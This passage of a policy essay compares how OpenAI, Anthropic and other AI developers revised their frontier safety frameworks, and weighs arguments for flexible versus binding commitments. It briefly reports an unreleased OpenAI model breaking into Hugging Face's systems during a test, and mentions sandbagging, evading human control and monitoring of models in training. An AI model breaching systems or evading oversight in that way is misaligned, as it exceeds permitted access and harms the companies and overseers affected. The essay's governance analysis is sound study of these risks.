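Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, welcomed the update overall but criticised the company for cutting this commitment without listing the cut among its changes. The change log supports his complaint. In one of its 12 entries, OpenAI promises more detail on how it draws out a model's abilities, but no entry mentions that it has narrowed its duty to test fine-tuned versions.

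OpenAI also left other weakened or dropped commitments out of the log. It had promised to test models whenever effective compute more than doubled, to have independent third parties audit its evaluations, and to send a monthly report to the advisory group, leadership and the board. Under version 2, it tests during development if its forecasts justify doing so, and seeks outside evaluations when it considers them necessary and feasible. Version 2 drops the monthly report, as well as the provisions for the board to receive documentation without asking and for leadership to consult the board when appointing the advisory group. The board can still demand reports.

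The log does list the removal of persuasion, the new treatment of nuclear weapons and the lower priority of safety drills, in which staff rehearsed emergencies. A reader who relied on it would know which subjects OpenAI had dropped but miss much of the change in who checks OpenAI's work.

The table compares the main clauses, using the same classes as for Anthropic.

| Clause | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Class |
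|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked | Outside the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Loosening |
| Self-replication | Tracked | Research category | Loosening |
| Sandbagging and undermining safeguards | Not listed separately | Research categories | Tightening |
| Helping anyone make a known biological or chemical weapon | Critical | High | Loosening |
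| Critical in cybersecurity | Exploits across all software projects | Exploits in many hardened critical systems | Tightening |
| Critical in AI research | Fully autonomous research | Superhuman research agent, or fivefold speed for months | Loosening |
| Number of levels | Four | Two | Neither |
| Release rule | Medium or lower after safeguards | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Neither clearly |
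| Tests of fine-tuned versions | For each kind of misuse | Depends on attackers' expected access | Loosening |
| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles | If forecasts justify them | Loosening |
| Independent audits | Promised | When OpenAI sees a need and finds them feasible | Loosening |
| Safety drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | No longer a priority | Loosening |
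| Reports to advisory group and board | Monthly | No fixed interval | Loosening |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own, on conditions | Loosening |
| Large-scale internal use at High in cybersecurity | No specific rule | Safeguards against misalignment | Tightening |
| Security at High | List of possible controls | List of required practices | Tightening |
| Publication of results | No detailed promise | Scope of tests, results and reasons for release | Tightening |

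OpenAI gave four reasons for the revision. Stronger models would need safeguards that took more planning, and more frequent releases required tests that could keep up. OpenAI also wanted to share its latest thinking as more companies built frontier models, and it had learned from a year of practice. These reasons help explain the new security list and the separate study of safeguards, but they do less to explain why the audits became optional or the monthly reports ended.

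OpenAI wrote that its models had not yet been capable enough to pose severe risks but that it was "on the cusp" of systems that would be. It loosened several rules shortly before it expected them to matter, though it also wrote its first detailed security requirements at the same time.

### The Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, covers some of what version 2 of the Preparedness Framework had dropped. It defines an incident as severe if a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's.

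OpenAI brings persuasion back under the name "harmful manipulation", which includes election interference and influence operations. It divides cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control into three tiers of ability, but has no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeats its view that monitoring a released model works better than testing beforehand. OpenAI has thus accepted manipulation as a risk it must manage, but has not restored a level that would block a release.

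OpenAI's tiers for loss of control cover part of its old autonomy category. A model in the top tier can outperform leading experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and evade human control without being reliably detected. OpenAI says these tiers may change substantially, except where they concern self-improvement.

For cyberattacks and biology, the new document adds a lower tier, and its upper two tiers largely repeat the High and Critical thresholds in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. Under the new document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but there is no explicit instruction to halt development at Critical, as there is in version 2. That instruction remains in force because the Preparedness Framework still applies.

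### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In version 2 of its framework, from April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still applying version 2 when it gave Astra that rating.

OpenAI had announced the coming revision two weeks earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's own announcement was milder, calling for a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. Axios also reported that most of the document dated from 2023, which is true of its basic design and some of its thresholds, but OpenAI had changed much of the rest in 2025.

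OpenAI designed the framework mainly to decide whether a model was safe to release, with stricter rules during development only at the Critical level. Rules about release offer little protection against harm that a model causes before that decision. One of OpenAI's unreleased models later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

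By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had already introduced stricter practices before revising the framework's text. It required monitoring whenever sufficiently capable models had access to tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. It estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It also required stronger isolation for software that runs model-written code. The company said it would combine these safeguards in the revised framework. These changes suggest that the revision will tighten the rules for training, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement what would happen to the existing thresholds or the duty to halt.

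#### The preparedness team

A dispute about staffing broke out in the same week. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people in charge of biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

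OpenAI denied the Financial Times story the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw the story. In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, so the disagreement is largely about whether they still form a team.

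The beta version of OpenAI's framework gave the preparedness team specific duties, including running the evaluations, watching for unknown dangers and writing the monthly report, so who did this work would have mattered for compliance. Version 2 assigns the team no duties by name, so OpenAI could divide the work without amending or breaching its framework.

#### Safety cases

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but called full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

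In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 卜淑情 (Bu Shuqing) described how OpenAI's safety procedure for training models is meant to work. The team that wants to train a model explains how it will train the model to behave well, contain it and monitor it. Someone from another team then looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run. If staff do not answer a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

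Bu also reported that OpenAI would judge the leaders of training runs partly on safety, give auditors enough access to check the argument, and publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

The individual veto is a notable change from version 2, under which the advisory group can only recommend. The automatic pause also takes the decision to stop away from people who may be under pressure to keep going. But OpenAI presented these as initial guidelines that it was still putting into practice and expected to change within weeks. It can also drop a guideline more easily than a clause in its main framework.

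OpenAI had not published a new Preparedness Framework by then. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its practices in research, internal use and public release. The company has introduced safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It has tightened its procedures in 2026 mainly through announcements and accounts of practice, so outsiders have to work out how these fit with the April 2025 thresholds.

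### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added to its framework. In version 2.0, released in February 2025, the company recommended a security level for each capability threshold and set out an approach to models that might deceive their overseers. It also said that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This loosened the framework, since Google DeepMind could now cite its rivals' conduct as a reason not to adopt them.

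In version 3.0, seven months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework that April, partly because it judged that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked danger. Google DeepMind had access to much the same research and reached the opposite conclusion, so OpenAI could have kept the category on the available evidence. Version 3.0 also extended Google DeepMind's safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research.

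The February 2026 version of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* also includes thresholds for harmful manipulation and loss of control, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy.

Meta and xAI have shorter histories of publishing frameworks. In its February 2025 framework, Meta committed not to release a model at its "high" level of risk and to stop developing one at its "critical" level until it had reduced the danger. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft the same month and promised a revised version within three months, but took about six. The delay shows that a developer can also weaken a commitment by publishing a promised revision late.

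### The overall direction

Comparing companies' policies at a single date cannot show whether the policies are getting stronger or weaker. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for example, found that 12 companies had published policies by March 2025. Twenty had promised to do so, 16 of them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The count of published policies shows how far the practice had spread, but it includes weak policies as well as strong ones.

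Counting the changes gives a rough measure of whether OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the most detailed records, loosened or tightened their frameworks. Of the 18 OpenAI changes in the table, 11 loosened the framework, five tightened it and two did neither clearly. Of Anthropic's 25 changes up to version 3.4, 15 loosened the framework, six tightened it and four did neither clearly. Together, 26 of the 43 changes loosened the frameworks and 11 tightened them.

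These totals depend on how one divides the text, and they give a dropped safety drill the same weight as a dropped commitment to pause. The kinds of change are more informative. Both companies mostly removed fixed tests, fixed intervals and rules that could stop a model, and mostly added new subjects to study and new reports to publish. Outsiders therefore know more about what the companies are doing but have fewer fixed rules to hold them to.

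Not all developers fit this pattern. Google DeepMind added more to its framework than it removed, and OpenAI moved towards stricter control of training in 2026. Williams and Freund had feared that other developers would loosen their frameworks after Anthropic did so in February 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest competitor, had not done so by the end of September. It had kept its written duty to halt at the Critical threshold, but it was rewriting the document that contained that duty.

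## The case for holding commitments loosely

A company that removes fixed tests and stopping rules from its safety framework may be escaping a burden or correcting a first draft that worked badly. Defenders of revision emphasise the second possibility. Their view resembles a theory of corporate strategy from the late 1970s, which held that an organisation does better if it commits gradually and changes course as it learns.

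### Quinn's logical incrementalism

James Brian Quinn, a professor at Dartmouth College's business school, studied how ten large corporations made major changes of strategy. He interviewed chief executives and wrote up cases such as General Motors' decision to make its cars smaller. He found that a company's overall strategy rarely came from the formal process described in the planning literature of the time, which consisted of analysing the market, setting goals and then pursuing them. He named the process he saw instead "logical incrementalism" in the article *Strategic change* (1978) and developed the idea in a book, *Strategies for Change* (1980). Quinn (1982) wrote in *Managing strategies incrementally* that a strategy emerges as managers' decisions interact with outside events and slowly alter their shared view of what makes sense.

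In *Managing Strategic Change*, the third article in his series, Quinn gave several reasons for moving step by step. Managers get better information if they wait. Different parts of a company need different lead times. Employees resist sudden change, and they carry out a plan more willingly if they helped shape it. An early decision can also build momentum in the wrong direction and shut out better options.

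Mintzberg, Ahlstrand and Lampel (2020) summarise the advice he drew from this for executives in *Strategy Safari*, a textbook on theories of strategy. Executives should begin by asking questions and generating options, and should deliberately avoid irreversible commitments. They should keep early goals vague and commitments tentative until they have enough information or agreement, and then use their authority to settle on a particular formulation. They should hold spare resources for unpredictable events. Once the strategy has settled, they should start changing it again so that it does not become rigid.

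Charles Lindblom, a political scientist at Yale, had earlier described government policy as "disjointed incrementalism", in which many people fix problems one at a time, with little regard for ultimate goals and no central coordination. Quinn agreed about the small steps but thought that top executives in well-run companies connected them, keeping a consistent pattern in mind across separate decisions and steering towards a strategy they could state. Adjustment is guided in this sense when the people in charge know how each step fits with the others.

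That can be hard to establish from outside. Mintzberg and colleagues note that Quinn's theory covers two processes. Executives may be working out what they want as they go, or they may already know and be advancing in steps small enough to avoid opposition. Gerry Johnson, another strategy scholar, warned in *Managing Change* against relying on managers' own accounts. He wrote that managers often describe their work in Quinn's terms, but that this does not show they behave that way.

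### How far a safety framework fits

Safety frameworks resemble Quinn's strategies in some ways. Developers write them under deep uncertainty, and top executives control the revisions. Developers have also deliberately left the distant parts vague. Anthropic, for example, says it intentionally left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

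Quinn's executives, however, start with broad goals and make them firmer as they learn. Anthropic and OpenAI started with precise rules, such as Anthropic's three-month testing interval and OpenAI's Medium ceiling for release, and later replaced many of them with general standards that they interpret themselves. Quinn might have said that the first versions committed the companies too early. But his theory also suggests that the rules should have become firmer as the companies gained experience, and only some of the revisions, such as OpenAI's list of required security practices, made them firmer.

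Quinn was also writing about commitment inside a company. Employees can ask their managers what a vague goal means and watch how the managers act. A safety framework also tells competitors, governments and the public what a developer will do. These readers cannot ask, and a vague promise gives them little to rely on.

Another difference is how much harm a mistake can do. *Strategy Safari* tells how Honda entered the American motorcycle market around 1960. Its managers expected to sell large machines, but these broke down on long American journeys. With no other choice, they began selling the small 50cc bikes they had been riding on errands, and sales rose dramatically. Honda could learn this way because a broken motorcycle does limited damage to a company's finances and reputation. An AI developer can learn from tests, near misses and minor incidents, but it can't wait until someone builds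 a weapon to find out that its weapons threshold was too high.

### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky made the fullest case for looser commitments in February 2026, when Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy. Few people know the subject better. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he was defending a policy whose drafting he had led.

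Karnofsky says the policies originally had three aims: to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He argues that none of these aims needs an unbreakable promise. It is enough that a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard it has publicly linked to safety. He says getting companies to pause voluntarily was never a core aim.

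His argument rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can specify good safety rules several generations of models ahead.
2. A wrong rule diverts effort from better protections and encourages people to satisfy its wording while neglecting its purpose.
3. If crossing a threshold carries a severe self-imposed penalty, staff come under pressure to find that a model has not crossed it.
4. For a long time, the evidence may show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high.
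5. A public target gets the most done when it is ambitious but achievable.

Karnofsky concludes that companies should make fewer rigid commitments and revise them more readily, and that Anthropic was right to drop its implied promise to pause unilaterally.

### Rules for models that do not yet exist

Karnofsky's main evidence that developers cannot write good rules far ahead is Anthropic's higher safety levels. He says people generally understood the old policy to require Anthropic to protect its weights from state-backed thieves once its models reached the next weapons thresholds and the upper AI research threshold. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar.

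A 2024 report by the research organisation RAND on securing model weights provides some independent support. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security, the highest of which, SL5, aims to stop top-priority operations by the institutions most capable of cyberattacks. They called SL5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community. SecurityWeek quoted a similar warning about models that interact with the internet.

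Anthropic cites the SL5 finding to show the scale of the problem, but the standard it now recommends to the industry is roughly SL4, one level lower. A finding that SL5 is out of reach does not show that SL4 is out of reach too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which concerns protecting research ideas, describes how higher security levels would substantially restrict ordinary research, but it also finds that meaningful improvements are possible at every level. A company that cannot reach the top level could still bind itself to a lower one.

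The difficulty did not surprise Karnofsky. Nevo and colleagues thank him as a contributor to their report, and he says he already thought protection against states would be unachievable if transformative AI came very soon. He had assumed that companies would object to impossible demands or find some solution when the time came. He had not expected people to treat the policies as firm promises that were very hard to change.

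Not knowing what safeguards to use can also be a reason to slow down. OpenAI left the safeguard for the Critical level unspecified, but it committed in advance to halting at that level if it had none.

Karnofsky replies that nobody can reliably specify the right conditions for a pause either. Whether a pause would help depends on the political climate at the time and on what evidence other people would find convincing. He thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, which he has described in a private document, but he has very little confidence that he could turn them into a dependable rule. This is a good argument against an automatic pause that nobody can lift, but a weaker one against a default pause that named people can override if they publish their reasons.

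### What a wrong rule costs

Karnofsky's evidence of diverted effort comes from Anthropic's security work. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company concentrated on a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its systems. Model weights are very large files, so these limits slow down anyone trying to steal them. He considers this focus a reasonable bet, but worries that Anthropic neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

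Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it had to stop sophisticated technical employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't have to, and he believes that under this reading Anthropic would probably have met the standard without the data limits. A badly specified rule can therefore waste effort even when everyone is trying to comply.

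People can also meet a target in a way that defeats its purpose. *Goals Gone Wild*, a paper on the harmful effects of setting goals, describes how executives at the energy-trading company Enron received large bonuses for meeting revenue goals, even in the company's final days, and ruined it by pursuing revenue instead of profit. Karnofsky similarly fears that staff who think a safety rule is unreasonable may work hard to meet only its literal terms, and come to resent safety policies in general. He therefore wants companies to reduce risk as much as they can for a given commercial cost.

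In Anthropic's case, the evidence for this is one senior insider's impressions. Outsiders cannot see which security projects the company would have chosen without the rule, so they cannot check whether those would have been better. Karnofsky himself is not sure that jailbreak protection deserved all the energy it got. Johnson's warning about managers' own accounts applies here, because the company that found the rule burdensome is also the one reporting what it learned from it.

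Even if Karnofsky is right about the misdirected effort, a company can fix a rule that targets the wrong thing by changing the target. Enron could have tied its bonuses to profit. Anthropic could have replaced its focus on weight theft with a broader security standard that was just as binding. Instead, it put much of the broader work into its Roadmap, whose goals are not binding. The evidence of misdirected effort supports changing what the commitments cover, but it does not justify making them less binding.

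### Pressure on the people who assess risk

Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds would have obliged Anthropic to slow down or stop. Karnofsky thought this would badly damage the company and bring little visible public benefit. He describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough, though he doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable judgements. He thinks staff can write more honestly in a Risk Report because a finding of high risk no longer has such drastic consequences.

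Some of Anthropic's conduct fits this account. In May 2025, when the consequence was a manageable set of safeguards, the company activated ASL-3 without proof that its model required them. In November 2026 it announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, under a policy that no longer automatically required a pause at that point. However, AI had also become much more capable by then, so the milder consequence may not explain the announcement. Severe consequences may also make an honest finding harder without always preventing one. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical in September 2026, although its framework still required a halt at that rating.

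Another remedy for a conflict of interest is to have an outside judge decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. A judge who loses nothing if it has would face much less of the pressure Karnofsky describes, and the company could leave the penalty in place.

Karnofsky supports outside review but did not want to require it immediately. A reviewer sees highly sensitive information and can criticise the company publicly, while the company may be unable to respond without revealing secrets. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do the work. He thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on a single company's practices. Version 3.0 therefore requires review only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky concedes the requirement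 should ideally start somewhat earlier and says the drafters ran short of time to refine it.

Despite these real obstacles, METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's Risk Report later in 2026. The obstacles are reasons to introduce outside judges carefully, but they do not show that softer rules are the better remedy. When softer rules attach few consequences to crossing a threshold, staff can report it candidly, but the report alone does not make the model safer.

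### The grey zone

Early proposals for scaling policies assumed that a company would reach a recognisable line early enough to prevent serious risk, with evidence clear enough to persuade governments to act. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake. He describes a grey zone, which begins when a developer can no longer make a good case that a risk is low and ends when it can make a convincing case that the risk is high. Anthropic calls it a "zone of ambiguity".

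Biology is the main example of a threshold that proved hard to judge. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even though it had supported a well-resourced randomised trial. Its threshold for AI research later proved similarly hard to judge, as METR's figure fell just short of the required doubling.

Ambiguous evidence makes it harder for a company to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped to use its thresholds as occasions to urge governments and other developers to adopt the same safeguards, but found that its own uncertainty weakened its argument. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused on such evidence would look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

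This is a persuasive case against counting on a pause to raise the alarm, but it does not settle whether the developer should continue. A company can act in the grey zone, as Anthropic did with ASL-3, by adding safeguards if it cannot show that the risk is low. It could apply the same principle to a pause. The objection would then be that pausing is far more burdensome than adding safeguards, which is a different argument from saying that the evidence is unclear.

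Developers also have some control over how long the grey zone lasts. Laboratory studies fall behind partly because companies release new models so quickly. Anthropic could wait for a study's results before releasing a stronger model, so that the evidence applied to its best available model. Waiting might be expensive, and the results might still be ambiguous, as they were in the biology trial. But since the speed of releases causes some of the uncertainty, that uncertainty is an odd reason to drop a rule that could have slowed them.

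### Ambitious but achievable targets

Karnofsky reached his view of targets by comparing three of Anthropic's goals. Protecting models against jailbreaks in a few dangerous subjects was difficult but possible, and he credits the policy with getting many teams to work on it. The ASL-3 security goal was easy on one reading and unrealistic on another. The safeguards expected at the next level were so far out of reach that preparing for them lost its urgency. Staff could try long shots, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements would not apply soon. He compares this to running a five-kilometre race, which he would finish faster if he were trying for a personal record than for a world record.

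He adds that a goal should be "robustly beneficial", meaning still worth pursuing even if circumstances change. Enron shows why this matters, since its executives achieved their revenue goals. For each goal in the Roadmap, Anthropic's staff asked who would have to be involved, whether those people thought it was feasible, and when the company might regret promising it.

If Anthropic misses a Roadmap goal, Karnofsky expects public embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. He believes such pressures also accounted for most of the old policy's effect, because once everyone knew the leadership supported a public goal, people would resist decisions that endangered it. He calls it an open question whether the new goals will be as powerful.

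We can't answer that question from the jailbreak example, because Anthropic intended its old policy to make important safeguards a requirement for launching new models, so staff who worked on jailbreaks risked more than embarrassment if they failed. The Roadmap goal of building a better method for finding jailbreaks is a closer test, since Anthropic met it early without any threat of a pause. But this was a single goal, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had been met.

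If a company chooses a safety target because it can reach it, reaching it may not make the company's models safe enough. Karnofsky accepts this, saying that one cannot set achievable goals by asking, in the abstract, what would keep total risk low. Anthropic could therefore meet every goal on its Roadmap and still have a model whose risks it considers too high.

### Easier revision or this revision

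Karnofsky makes a general case for revising safety policies and also defends one revision, the removal of the pause commitment. The limits of foresight and the waste of misdirected effort support the general case. These reasons apply to any developer and almost any clause, and they are equally good reasons to tighten a rule that has proved too lax. But they do not show why the pause commitment in particular should be removed.

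The pressure on risk assessors and the grey zone are mainly relevant to the 2026 revision. They explain why a pause requirement may work badly if it depends on a company's own finding that a model has crossed a threshold. They do not show that policies should be easier to amend in general. Easier amendment might relieve some of the pressure on assessors, but only because everyone would expect the company to change the rule before it had to pause.

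The principle about targets supports Anthropic's decision to write a Roadmap, but it is also a reason not to make the Roadmap easy to revise. A public target motivates people because missing it is embarrassing, and a company that can lower the target whenever it struggles avoids the embarrassment. Karnofsky wants future changes to take some effort, though somewhat less than the new policy, which he first pushed for in February 2025. He asks critics to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

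That is a reasonable standard for someone who can see the evidence, but outsiders often see only what the company publishes. Karnofsky's approach also depends heavily on who works at the company. He says that these policies have most of their effect through employees who take them seriously, and acknowledges that a company free to do the right thing is also free to do nothing. He thinks a strict promise would hardly help if a company cared little about safety, because the company would abandon the promise as soon as it began to hurt the company. He hopes that outsiders will compare companies' Risk Reports and Roadmaps and put pressure on those that produce poor ones.

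Karnofsky also explained why Anthropic did not keep the old policy until it needed the escape clause. He said the old requirements were distorting safety work every day and staff could not follow two incompatible plans. A last-minute change would also have led other developers to think they could scrap a commitment once it became inconvenient. Anthropic adds that it could have kept the higher levels and defined them so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Removing the commitment openly was more honest than making it meaningless. But because Anthropic acted early, nobody found out whether the company would have paused.

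## The case for commitments that are costly to undo

Karnofsky argues for flexibility because a company learns more after it has written a rule. The opposing argument is that the company's incentives also change in that time, so a promise it made sincerely may later look too burdensome to keep. Economists and political theorists have studied this problem since at least the 1950s, and several concluded that people and institutions can sometimes do better by giving up options.

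### Giving up options

Precommitment means removing a future option, or attaching a penalty to it, to keep oneself from taking it later. The usual example is from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The political theorist Jon Elster built a general account of self-binding around this story. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he writes that people bind themselves against passion, changes in their preferences and time inconsistency by removing options, penalizing them, delaying them, or avoiding learning that they exist. Elster treats this as the exception, since in most of life people rightly want more options.

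Precommitment can also benefit someone by changing what other people do, even though it makes one of his own options worse. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and a seller who knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so he would walk away, and the seller does best to accept $16,000.

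The weakness of the bet is that the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel it. The third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so he has good reason to accept. Schelling calls such a forfeit a "transfer cost", because another person receives what the promiser loses and the two can negotiate to cancel it. With a "real cost", nobody receives what the promiser loses, so nobody can sell him a release. If the buyer had made bets with many people, for example, bringing them all into the negotiation might be prohibitively expensive.

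Schelling illustrates promises with the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. Few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. By giving others a way to hurt it if it breaks its word, the company gives them a reason to trust its promises.

The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle distinguished in 1991 between two kinds of credible commitment. A commitment is credible in the motivational sense if the promiser will still want to keep it when the time comes, and in the imperative sense if the promiser will have to keep it regardless. Sánchez-Cuenca (1997), in *Institutional commitments and democracy*, objects that the motivational kind isn't a commitment at all, because nobody needs to bind themselves to do what they would do anyway. He also points out that a commitment can leave the promiser free to choose. Hernán Cortés sank his boats so that his men could not retreat from Mexico,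 but a dieter who authorises his boss to cut his pay by 5% for each kilo he gains can still overeat and accept the pay cut.

A developer that puts a promised safeguard in place may have found it affordable and worth having. We can then infer little from its record about what it would do if keeping the same promise meant holding back its best model for a year.

#### Who is bound

Elster (2000) came to doubt that people in politics often bind themselves. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with the remark that "in politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. He notes that Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast, also put wax in the rowers' ears.

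Safety frameworks fit Seip's remark fairly well. They bind employees who would like to release a model sooner, and the leaders who write them may also hope to influence rivals and future executives. The leaders are bound least, because they can propose amendments.

Sánchez-Cuenca distinguishes between committing oneself to a rule and being committed to what the rule says. A government that bans itself from subsidising state companies is committed to withholding the money, but how firmly it is committed to the ban depends on how hard the ban is to repeal. Likewise, a pause clause commits a company to pausing while the clause exists, and the amendment procedure determines how committed the company is to keeping the clause.

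He adds that rules can never bind as tightly as ropes. Article 79 of the German constitution forbids changes to certain fundamental articles, but legislators could amend Article 79 itself. Similarly, an AI company's board can change nearly any policy it has adopted, so a framework can at most make revision difficult.

### Time inconsistency

A plan is time-inconsistent when it is the best one to announce but no longer the one its author prefers when the time comes to act. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrate this with a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, dams and levees to protect them are worth the cost. A government announces that it will not build any. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know a sensible government would protect existing houses, so they build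 on the plain, and the army's engineers then build the dams and levees.

Everyone in this example acts sensibly and without malice. At each point, the government does what is best given its situation, which Kydland and Prescott call a "consistent" policy. It does worse than it would under an "optimal" policy, the best plan chosen at the start and then followed, because what people do today depends on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. Once the houses are built, the government has no reason to consider how its decision influenced the builders.

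Kydland and Prescott show that the best policy set in advance and the best policy chosen at each step coincide if later policy doesn't affect people's earlier decisions, or if that effect makes no difference to overall welfare. Their argument therefore applies to a safety promise only if somebody changes their behaviour because of it; otherwise, the promise might as well be flexible.

Economists were most interested in the application to inflation. A government can briefly reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. People come to expect this and adjust, so the country ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than if the government had kept prices stable. The background paper for the Nobel Prize (2004), which the two economists shared, describes the time consistency problem as the article's key insight. It was surprising that the problem could arise in a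 society of identical households. Complaints about government are easy to explain when the ruler is greedy or citizens have conflicting goals, as Stokey (2003) observes in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*.

An AI developer also has an ordinary conflict of interest, because it would suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and so its preferences differ from the public's from the start. Kydland and Prescott's result implies that even a company whose goals matched the public's could do better by binding itself, if other people's present decisions depended on its future decisions.

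Their remedy was a set of simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker deviated. They also wanted changes to be difficult and slow except in emergencies, and suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. Two years is a very long time in AI, but even a short delay could matter. With a 30-day wait, for example, Anthropic's last-minute narrowing of its ASL-3 security standard would have taken effect three weeks after the company activated ASL-3.

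Douglass North and Barry Weingast studied how England's rulers came to be bound by law in the seventeenth century. According to PolicyEd's *Credible Commitments*, they argued that rules a sovereign can easily revise have quite different economic effects from identical rules that he cannot revise. In 1985, the United States Congress passed a law meant to balance the budget by 1991 through automatic spending cuts. As Sánchez-Cuenca recounts, Congress exempted some crucial programmes, changed the schedule of cuts in 1987 and repealed the law in 1990. The deficit in 1991 was $265 billion. Sánchez-Cuenca thinks the law lacked credibility mainly because Congress could repeal it as easily as it had passed it.

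### The argument for AI developers

Applied to an AI developer, the argument runs:

1. When a pause falls due, the company will bear much of the cost but receive only a small part of the benefit, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people.
2. It will therefore be tempted to drop the promise, even if it made the promise sincerely.
3. Rivals, governments and prospective employees decide what to do now partly on the basis of what they expect the company to do then.
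4. They can foresee the temptation, so they have little reason to rely on a promise that the company can cheaply undo.
5. A penalty for revising the promise changes what the company will want to do, and so what others can expect of it.

If all this is true, a company that wants people to rely on its safety promises should make them costly to revise.

The unequal split of losses and benefits is hard to dispute, since a company's owners can lose roughly what the company is worth, while a catastrophe could do far more harm to other people. But this imbalance doesn't necessarily tempt a company to avoid pausing. Many people at these companies care about the public, and leaders who gave enough weight to other people's losses would pause without having promised to. Anthropic removed its pause commitment on competitive grounds, which suggests that such concern may not be enough, though the company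 would reply that pausing alone would not have made anyone safer.

There is some evidence that people acted on these promises. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, accepts that the policy played some role in recruiting people who cared about safety. It is much less clear that any rival held back a model because it expected Anthropic to do the same.

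The same evidence counts against the claim that people discount promises that are easy to undo. Anthropic's policy always said that the company could revise it, and many people relied on it anyway, so for a while Anthropic got some of the benefits of being bound without being bound. Some observers have since adjusted. Zvi Mowshowitz, for example, now wants the company to say that it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them. Such lost trust may be most of the penalty for a revision, so a company that has already lost it has less to lose by breaking its next promise.

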